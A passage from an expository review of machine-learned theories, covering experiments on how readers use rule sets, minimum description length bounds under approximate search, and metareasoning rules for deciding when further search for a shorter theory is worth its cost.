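where m is the number of rule patterns, p is the number of basic relations and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game these are 4, 2 and 2, so each additional rule multiplies the set by 4 × 2³ = 32. Since 32 is 2⁵, this amounts to a limit on length in which each rule takes 5 bits. From participants' written accounts of their moves, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online group could grasp about two rules and a group of students about four. That gives sets of 1,024 and about a million programs. The three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion.

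Under the second condition, an explanation brings no benefit if working through it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols that a reader handles at each step. A board of nine squares counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square. Finding a single legal move from it counts as 34, but the engine counts the condition that a player makes a legal move as just one atom. By this measure of effort, the one-move strategy brings no benefit because it only describes what a player would do anyway.

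A longer program can be easier to use by this second measure. An earlier system, MIGO, learned to win at noughts and crosses without the concept of a pair. Its rules for winning in three moves contain 6 atoms, compared with 15 for MIPlain's, and both also rely on their rules for winning in two. But someone following MIGO's rules has to look ahead at the opponent's possible replies, while someone following MIPlain's can avoid much of that work by counting pairs. Ai and colleagues calculate that MIPlain's longer program takes less effort to run, but they did not give MIGO's program to participants, so this advantage is still a prediction.

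The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Correcting for the three kinds of position lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which only the harmful effect meets. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. A further trial of the Island Game left only nine students to analyse, two of whom had no explanations.

The cause of the harm is also unclear. The positions that took three moves to win were harder and also came with a longer explanation, and no group received a shorter explanation of the same positions. The limits of two and four rules came from people in the same trials, so the results aren't an independent test of those limits. Still, the results are a counterexample to the assumption that a correct and readable rule can only help.

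Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some participants also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Counting the atoms in a theory does not measure the effect of order, because the total is the same whatever order the reader follows.

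The wording also matters. In most of these studies, researchers turned rules into English with hand-made templates or manual adjustments. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a separate study despite its similar title, language models wrote the explanations. Some models interpreted the learned programs, others summarised the interpretations, and others evaluated the summaries. The explanations were meant to teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to examine next. The experimenters compared people who received them with people who learned from examples alone and people who read concise explanations by experts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations from language models are not yet good enough to teach the strategy. A short program may therefore lose some of its value if a language model has to explain it.

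### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

An experimenter has to vary the features of a set of rules separately to find out which ones make the rules hard to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this with rules they wrote themselves. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens in one version and their medical treatment in another, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In a typical rule, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is in a certain mood.

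Participants did three kinds of task. They predicted what the rules would recommend, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether a change in one observation would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who had passed a practice test and hadn't paused for too long. These are the additional seconds that people took to give a correct answer:

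| Change to the rules | Medical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. Each one took readers about as much time as five or six extra lines. Both effects of concepts were significant in both versions, whereas repeating conditions had no significant effect in either. (Lage and colleagues write that the length of the rules had a significant effect only in the recipe version, but their own table points to the medical version.)

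The fourth row shows that readers were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring combination had its own name and definition than when it was written out in each rule. This is surprising, because naming the combination shortens the rules that use it. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the text harder to scan.

The aliens' concepts differ from "parent" and "pair" in ways that may explain why those two were more useful. Readers already know what a parent is, and the concept replaces eight rules with three. Participants in the Island Game learned about pairs before they needed them, and counting pairs saves them from looking ahead. The aliens' concepts were new in every question, appeared only twice in the rules, and saved no reasoning, because the reader needed all of them to reach the answer. A named concept plausibly helps if people already know it or will use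 it often enough to justify learning it. Neither Lage and colleagues nor Muggleton and colleagues varied familiarity and frequency of use separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulties would mostly show up as longer times. The practice test also removed many people who might have made mistakes. Harder rules could well reduce accuracy among less careful readers or under time pressure.

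People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed observation than to predict a recommendation, and they were less often right. A theory that people can easily use to continue a sequence may still be hard to use for working out what would have happened if one sensor had started differently.

### What people prefer

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of rules without using them. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases. Learning programs had found the rules in data on traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The 390 participants made 2,958 judgments, of which 2,056 were about which rule in a pair was more plausible. Participants preferred longer rules in two of the four domains and showed no preference for shorter ones in any.

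The mushroom data illustrate why a longer rule may appeal to people. One short rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A longer rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk, covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules more convincing because they describe more of what the mushrooms have in common. Similarly, a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a reader learns much more about elephants from a description that also mentions their size, tusks and grey skin.

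More detail can also mislead people. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their findings to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. The extra detail makes the description more vivid but cannot make it more probable. The participants weren't experts and were told they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct, so their preferences are not evidence that longer rules are better.

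Earlier studies had conflicting results. As Fürnkranz and colleagues report, Johan Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people used larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. In 2016, Rok Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relation between the size of decision trees and their difficulty. But when Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students in 2011 which of two models was more understandable, the students sometimes chose the larger one.

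The findings disagree partly because participants had different tasks. People who have to work through a model take longer when it is larger, and they notice the extra time. Lage and colleagues' participants rated explanations as harder to use when they had more lines and more concepts. Length adds little work when people only read two rules and say which sounds right, and the additional conditions may look like supporting evidence. An explanation that other people will accept may therefore need to be longer than a theory used to make predictions by hand.

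### How people shorten sequences themselves

These readers received finished rules, but in other experiments people receive only a sequence and are tested on their memory of it. In 2021, Samuel Planton, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues studied sequences made from two sounds or two images. They used a small formal language that can describe repetitions, alternations and patterns nested inside one another. In this language, A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B has a short description because it repeats two A's followed by two B's. An irregular sequence of the same length needs a longer description. Participants became familiar with a sequence and then had to notice when an item was wrong. They found this harder, and rated the sequence as more complex, when its shortest description was longer. Description length predicted their performance better than measures based only on how often one item follows another.

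That language is the same for everyone. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, propose that people build up their own language as they learn. In their model, a learner looks for a program that reproduces a sequence and tries to minimise

errors + β × length of the program

This trade-off has the same form as the two-part objective of the minimum description length principle, except that β weights length here and errors in the engine's noise-tolerant version. The model adds two features to the trade-off.

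The first is a limit on computing, which means the learner can consider only a limited number of candidate programs and revisit only some of its earlier decisions. Suppose it hears D, E, F, B. It may accept the simple program "climb from D" and count the B as an error, since the program predicts a G. If three more B's follow, it can revise the explanation to "climb, then repeat B". A learner that couldn't revisit earlier decisions would be stuck with the first explanation.

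The second is a library of program parts that have already been useful. The learner can refer to a stored part instead of spelling it out, so a later sequence with the same part has a shorter description. The learner is also more likely to try that part during its search. It keeps one library for the current melody and another that carries over from melody to melody. Two people with the same capacity can therefore need descriptions of different lengths for the same sequence, because their past experience differs.

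Zhou and colleagues tested this online with 96 people. Each learned five melodies in segments of about 15 notes, first copying a segment with visual cues and then playing it from memory. After five segments, they predicted how the melody would continue.

People got 46 per cent of the notes wrong when they played from memory, much better than the 83 per cent expected from random choice. Their errors tended to make the melody simpler. Errors that fitted a shorter program were more than five times as common as errors that copied earlier notes. People also paused where the model predicted a boundary between parts of a program. They remembered a segment less accurately when the model's program for it, using the library built up by then, was longer.

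The model with two libraries best accounted for 53 of the 96 people. A model with one library was best for 21, and a model with a fixed language, which learns nothing from melody to melody, was best for 17. Description length in the fixed language also predicted errors, even when the analysis included description length under the growing libraries, so both measures seem to capture something about difficulty.

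The experiment gives only indirect support for the claim that learning depends on order. Zhou and colleagues inferred each person's library from the fit of the model. They didn't assign people to learn the same melodies in different orders, though they propose that experiment as future work. The model's predictions of how many errors each person would make when continuing a melody also correlated rather weakly with the actual numbers (0.23), though more strongly than the other models' predictions did.

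### A cost function for human readers

Together, the experiments suggest that a theory's length matters to people when it is measured in concepts they already have. The definition of "great-grandparent" takes 32 atoms when it uses only fathers and mothers, and 8 when it first defines "parent". For a reader who already knows what a parent is, only one rule in the shorter version is new, and it has 4 atoms. A reader who also knows "grandparent" can define a great-grandparent as a parent of a grandparent, which takes 3 atoms.

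The Apperception Engine's cost measure adds nothing for introducing a new property. If the times that Lage and colleagues measured carried over to the engine's theories, a measure designed for readers would add about as much for each unfamiliar concept as for five or six extra rules. This penalty would be smaller or zero for concepts the reader knows, so the measure would need a list of them. It would also need a way to recognise them, because the engine calls the concepts it invents q1 and q2 even when they correspond to something familiar.

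Reusing a known concept should slow readers only a little, since repetition hardly slowed Lage and colleagues' participants. The engine's atom count, however, includes a condition six times if it appears in six rules.

A measure of a theory's difficulty for readers would also have to include the work of applying it. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe about driving directions to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. The directions are short, but a driver who follows them has to check every street. Levin complexity partly measures this work because it penalizes running time. However, it counts a computer's steps and adds only one bit when they double, whereas doubling the steps a person has to do by hand would probably matter far more.

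The weights would depend on the readers. Computer science students at Imperial College answered nearly all of Muggleton and colleagues' questions correctly, while pupils at a German middle school seem to have been overwhelmed by the explanations for noughts and crosses. A designer could choose weights for a particular group but would have to fix them before looking at the theories, as with any description language.

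None of these experiments used theories from the Apperception Engine, but its record of two sensors would suit such an experiment well. The state machine and the ring that the engine found for that record both have 15 atoms and make the same predictions. An experimenter could give each theory to a different group and ask both groups to predict later readings by hand. Because the theories are equally long and equally accurate, the groups' times and mistakes could show which is easier to understand.

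## When further search is worth its cost

Once a search has found a theory that fits the record, the user can accept it or run the search longer, which may or may not find a shorter one. Evans and colleagues set a limit in advance of four hours per sequence for the Apperception Engine. Whether that is too long or too short depends on what the user will do with the theory.

### The value of a computation

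Research on rational metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason, treats further computing as a purchase with an uncertain return. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed balancing the benefits of additional computation against the costs of acting on a partial result. Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, give the definition. (The two papers date from 1987 and 1995, and 2013 is the year of their online editions.) In words, it is

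net value = expected utility of the result after more computing − utility of the current result − cost of the computing

The cost of further search includes any harm done by the delay. Search should continue only while its net value is positive. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, describes part of the work on Protos, a system that applied this rule to urgent medical decisions. Protos narrowed the upper and lower limits on a probability that the decision depended on, and stopped when further narrowing was no longer worth the wait.

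Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the same idea for search programs. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from their book, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than the gain justifies, and those that can't make a difference. Searching for a shorter theory can easily be the second kind. Evans and colleagues' three hand-written theories of the two sensors make identical predictions, so replacing the 16-atom theory with the 12-atom one doesn't help someone who only wants to predict the next reading, though it may help someone who has to read the theory.

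Deciding whether to search further is difficult because the user needs to know the value of a computation before doing it. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) notes that this value is hard to compute and that approximating it has become a separate research subject. Horvitz and Klein say that researchers usually keep the problem manageable by making short-sighted assumptions, such as considering only the next step.

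An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop searching too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) studies an agent that has to predict, for example, whether a share price will go up or down. A correct prediction earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each step of thought carries a fixed penalty. Suppose that the agent starts with no opinion and that each step adds one vote for "up" or "down". After one vote for "up", its probability for "up" is 2/3 and its expected reward is 1/3. One more vote can only extend the lead or produce a tie, and "up" is still as good a guess as any in either case, so the next step on its own doesn't raise the expected reward. But after a tie, a further vote would favor one side. An agent that takes one more step, and then another only if there is a tie, raises its expected reward from 0.33 to 0.40 and takes 1⅓ more steps on average. This is worthwhile whenever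 the penalty per step is less than 0.05, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would stop immediately however small the penalty.

The same is true of the engine's search. Many templates contain no theory that fits, so there may be almost no chance of finding an improvement in the next template but a good chance of finding one in the next ten.

### Stopping a few bits short

A user who stops early may be left with a theory that isn't the cheapest. Li and colleagues examine what this does to the guarantee that minimum description length gives about prediction. They score each theory by

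λ × L(theory) + L(data given theory)

where λ is a weight on the theory's length. Under what they call additive approximation, the predictor may use any theory whose score is at most C bits above the lowest. It has to stay within that margin at every step of the sequence. Like Poland and Hutter, they assume that the true source of the sequence is on the predictor's list of theories.

If λ is at least 1, the expected squared error, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is then at most

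336 × λ × 2^(C/λ) / w

where w is the prior weight of the true source. So the guarantee survives, and the predicted probabilities still approach the true ones. But when λ is 1, every extra bit of slack doubles the bound.

A sequence without noise shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose the true theory has k bits, and the predictor may use any unrefuted theory up to C bits longer than the shortest one. It may then use theories of up to k + C bits, so the limit on its mistakes rises from 2^k − 1 to 2^(k + C) − 1. If an atom takes 4 bits, allowing theories one atom longer than the shortest multiplies this limit by about 16. These limits are for the worst case, but Li and colleagues construct examples in which the error grows almost as fast as their bound.

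A heavier weight on length makes slack less harmful, because 10 bits of slack in the score then admit fewer extra bits of theory. It also has a price, since a short wrong theory has to accumulate more errors before a longer correct one displaces it. For C = 10, the part of the bound that depends on λ works out as follows:

| λ | λ × 2^(10/λ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 19 |
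| 20 | 28 |

The guarantee fails when λ is below 1. Li and colleagues prove this for a list containing every source whose probabilities a computer can estimate, using a fair coin as the counterexample. After 100 tosses, the theory that the coin is fair requires about 100 bits to encode the data. A theory that stores the 100 results requires about 100 bits for itself and none for the data. Setting λ to ½ halves the weight on the theory's own length, so the stored theory wins with a total of about 50 bits. It then predicts the next toss with certainty and is wrong half the time, and this can happen again after every toss.

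Users of the engine's noise-tolerant version can end up in this region without noticing, because its weight β applies to the errors rather than to the theory's length. Setting β too high therefore has the same effect as setting λ too low. If one reading in ten is wrong, the right β is 3.2 bits, and a user who chooses 6.4 is in effect using a λ of ½. The engine's language reduces this risk somewhat, because its brute-force theory of a single light needs four atoms per reading, so a theory that stores the record is long.

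Slack measured as a percentage is worse. Li and colleagues show that a predictor that may use any theory within a fixed percentage of the lowest score can keep making errors forever, whatever the value of λ. For the fair coin, a rival theory that heads comes up 55 per cent of the time needs about 1.007 bits per toss instead of 1, an excess of 0.7 per cent. The rival therefore stays within a margin of 1 per cent however many tosses the predictor sees, whereas a fixed margin of 10 bits rules it out after about 1,400 tosses on average.

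Percentages are much less dangerous when there is no noise. The true theory then has no errors to encode, so the lowest score is at most that theory's weighted length. Ten per cent of a 20-atom theory is 2 atoms, however long the record is.

A user can't tell from any of this what the next hour of search is worth. The bounds cover an infinite sequence and run into the millions for a source of 20 bits, so a user can learn almost nothing from them about the next reading after a ten-step record. They do show that a user who accepts a small fixed surplus will learn more slowly but still succeed eventually, provided the true source is on the list.

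### A worked decision

The following example uses invented dollar amounts and measured accuracy gaps. A further four-hour run costs $4, and each correct prediction is worth $0.10. The gaps are those that Evans and colleagues found between the engine with and without cost minimisation:

| Gain in accuracy | Value over 100 predictions | Value over 1,000 predictions | Predictions needed to recover $4 |
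|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points (automata) | $0.06 | $0.60 | About 6,700 |
| 3.4 points (letters) | $0.34 | $3.40 | About 1,200 |
| 16.7 points (music) | $1.67 | $16.70 | About 240 |

With 100 predictions, no run pays for itself. With 1,000, only the gain on music does.

The table presents a favourable case for further search. Its gaps compare the first theory the engine found with the best one it had after up to four hours, so someone who has already searched for four hours should expect less from another four. A prediction here also covers a whole withheld step and counts only if every value is right. The music gap comes from only thirty pieces, and its approximate 95 per cent interval ran from 7 percentage points in favour of the first theory to 40 in favour of the best one. Over 1,000 predictions, that is anything from a loss of $7 to a gain of $40, before subtracting the $4.

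Suppose that nobody needs predictions, but ten people will work with the theory. Their time is worth $1 a minute, and a shorter theory would save each of them five minutes, for a total saving of $50. If the run has a 30 per cent chance of finding such a theory, its expected value is $15. The run is then worth its cost even if accuracy doesn't improve, and would be at any chance above 8 per cent.

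The conclusion depends heavily on the five minutes saved per reader, the least well measured term in the calculation. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, readers took about 1.0 to 1.2 seconds longer per question for each extra line in a set of rules. If that carried over to the engine's theories, removing one rule would save a reader five minutes only after 250 to 300 questions. If each reader had ten questions, the saving would be worth at most $2 in total, and a 30 per cent chance of it would be worth at most $0.60. Removing an unfamiliar concept would save more, about 6 seconds per question, but a search that minimises atoms doesn't necessarily remove concepts. Before justifying a long search by its benefit to readers, a user should measure how long a few readers take with theories of different lengths.

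### Rules for stopping

Few users will estimate all these quantities for every sequence, so they need a simpler rule. The simplest is a fixed time limit. Besides the engine's four hours, Sharma and colleagues allowed their rule learner 1,000 seconds per trial, and 180 seconds for each attempt to find a good combination of rules. A limit makes computing time predictable and can give rival systems the same amount of time. But because it doesn't depend on progress, it may interrupt a search that is still improving or prolong one that found its best theory in the first minute.

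Another rule is to stop when the search has gone a set period without an improvement. Horvitz and Klein's work on theorem proving supplies a justification. Their program tests a claim by searching for a counterexample, and the longer it searches without finding one, the more probable the claim becomes. If w is the claim and S is the share of the search completed without success, Bayes' rule gives

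p(w | S) = p(w) / (p(w) + p(S | not w) × (1 − p(w)))

For a search among theories, w can be the claim that no shorter theory exists. Suppose, in the example with ten readers, that the 30 per cent chance of success came from a 60 per cent chance that a shorter theory exists and a 50 per cent chance that a run finds it if it does. Each failed run then lowers the value of the next:

| Run | Chance that a shorter theory exists | Chance that this run finds it | Expected value |
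|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | $15.00 |
| 2 | 43% | 21% | $10.71 |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | $6.82 |
| 4 | 16% | 8% | $3.95 |

At $4 a run, the user should stop after three failed runs, or twelve hours without an improvement. How long to keep trying depends on the stakes as well as on the search. For example, with twice as many readers, a fourth run would be worth $7.89, so the user should pay for it.

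These figures assume that every run has the same chance of finding a shorter theory if one exists. Horvitz and Klein measured this kind of probability, rather than assuming it, by running their prover on many randomly generated problems. The engine's chances probably vary a good deal, because it may have to work through several unhelpful templates before it reaches one with the extra object or property that a shorter theory needs. It may therefore go for a period without improvement because of the order of the templates, even when there is still a shorter theory to find.

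A proven lower bound avoids this guesswork. Some solvers can show, before they finish, that no theory in the template has a cost below a certain amount. If the current theory has a cost of 15 and the bound is 14, further search in that template can remove at most one atom. A user can sometimes work out a bound by hand. For the automaton rule 0, any theory needs 22 starting facts and at least one atom in a rule to switch the first cell off, so the engine can stop as soon as it finds a theory with a cost of 23. The gap between cost and bound is also the kind of slack that Li and colleagues analyse, provided the user sets the tolerance in atoms or bits and, for noisy data, never as a percentage. However, a bound may take longer to prove than a good theory takes to find, and a solver's bound covers only one template.

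For a user who wants only predictions, the most direct way to decide whether to keep searching is to check whether the near-shortest theories agree on the next symbol. If they do, finding a slightly shorter one probably won't change the prediction, and Russell and Wefald advise against such computation. The three theories of the two sensors would agree at every future step.

Whether the near-shortest theories agree depends on how many extra atoms are allowed. After a light has read "on" and then "off", the theories of 2 and 3 atoms both keep it off forever, so the theories within one atom of the shortest agree. Widening the margin to three atoms adds the alternating theory, which predicts "on". Theories from one template may also agree because they share its limits, so comparing predictions is a safer test when the theories come from different templates, as the state machine and the ring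 do. The test takes extra time because the solver must list several theories instead of one, and it doesn't help choose which theory people should read.

These rules can be used together. Someone who wants predictions could stop once the predictions agree, while someone who wants an explanation could stop when the gap to a proven bound is too small for readers to notice. Both would still want a time limit, because neither condition is certain to be met.

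### Curves of quality against search time

To set a sensible time limit or waiting period, a user needs to know how quality rises with search time. Horvitz and Klein illustrate such curves with sorting programs. Shellsort and selection sort produce useful partial results if interrupted, while heapsort is less flexible. Searches for theories differ in a similar way. When a search proceeds strictly in order of size, as Cropper and Morel's Popper does on data without noise, the first fitting theory it finds is the smallest. Its curve is therefore a single step, and the user never has to decide whether to keep searching for a better theory. The engine's curve is a staircase, because it finds a first theory and then occasionally a better one.

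For the automata, the music and the letter sequences, the published results include the accuracy of the engine's first and final theories, but not the time at which it found the first. On longer arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Baek and colleagues' Neural Theorizer, a neural system from 2026, rose from about 2 to about 70 per cent when it generated 1,024 candidate programs for each pair of observations instead of one.

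Results for one program and for 1,024 don't determine how the gain is spread between them, which matters for deciding when to stop. Going from one program to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and if each added the same amount, it would add about 7 percentage points. The first doubling would require one extra program and the last 512, so a user might gladly run the early ones and skip the last. If most of the gain came at the end instead, stopping halfway would waste nearly all the computation used.

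Robot motion planning has the same problem. A planner finds a path that avoids the obstacles, then keeps shortening it until the planner is stopped. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) notes that the relation between path quality and computing time is usually not well understood in advance. It models the choice to stop or continue as a Markov decision process, in which each choice leads to new states with certain probabilities. It then computes the best policy by value iteration, which accounts for the value of later choices.

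A user of the engine could do the same after running it on a few dozen sequences from one domain, logging the time and cost of every theory it stores, and scoring each theory on withheld symbols. Suppose the log showed that the first and second extra runs each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a shorter theory, but that the third has a 50 per cent chance because it reaches templates with an additional object. (These figures are also invented.) With $50 at stake and $4 per run, the first run by itself is worth only $2.50, less than its price. But working backwards from the third run shows that the first is worth starting. The third run has a net value of $25 − $4 = $21. The second is worth $2.50 − $4, plus a 95 per cent chance of going on to the third, which comes to $18.45. The same calculation gives the first run a net value of about $16.
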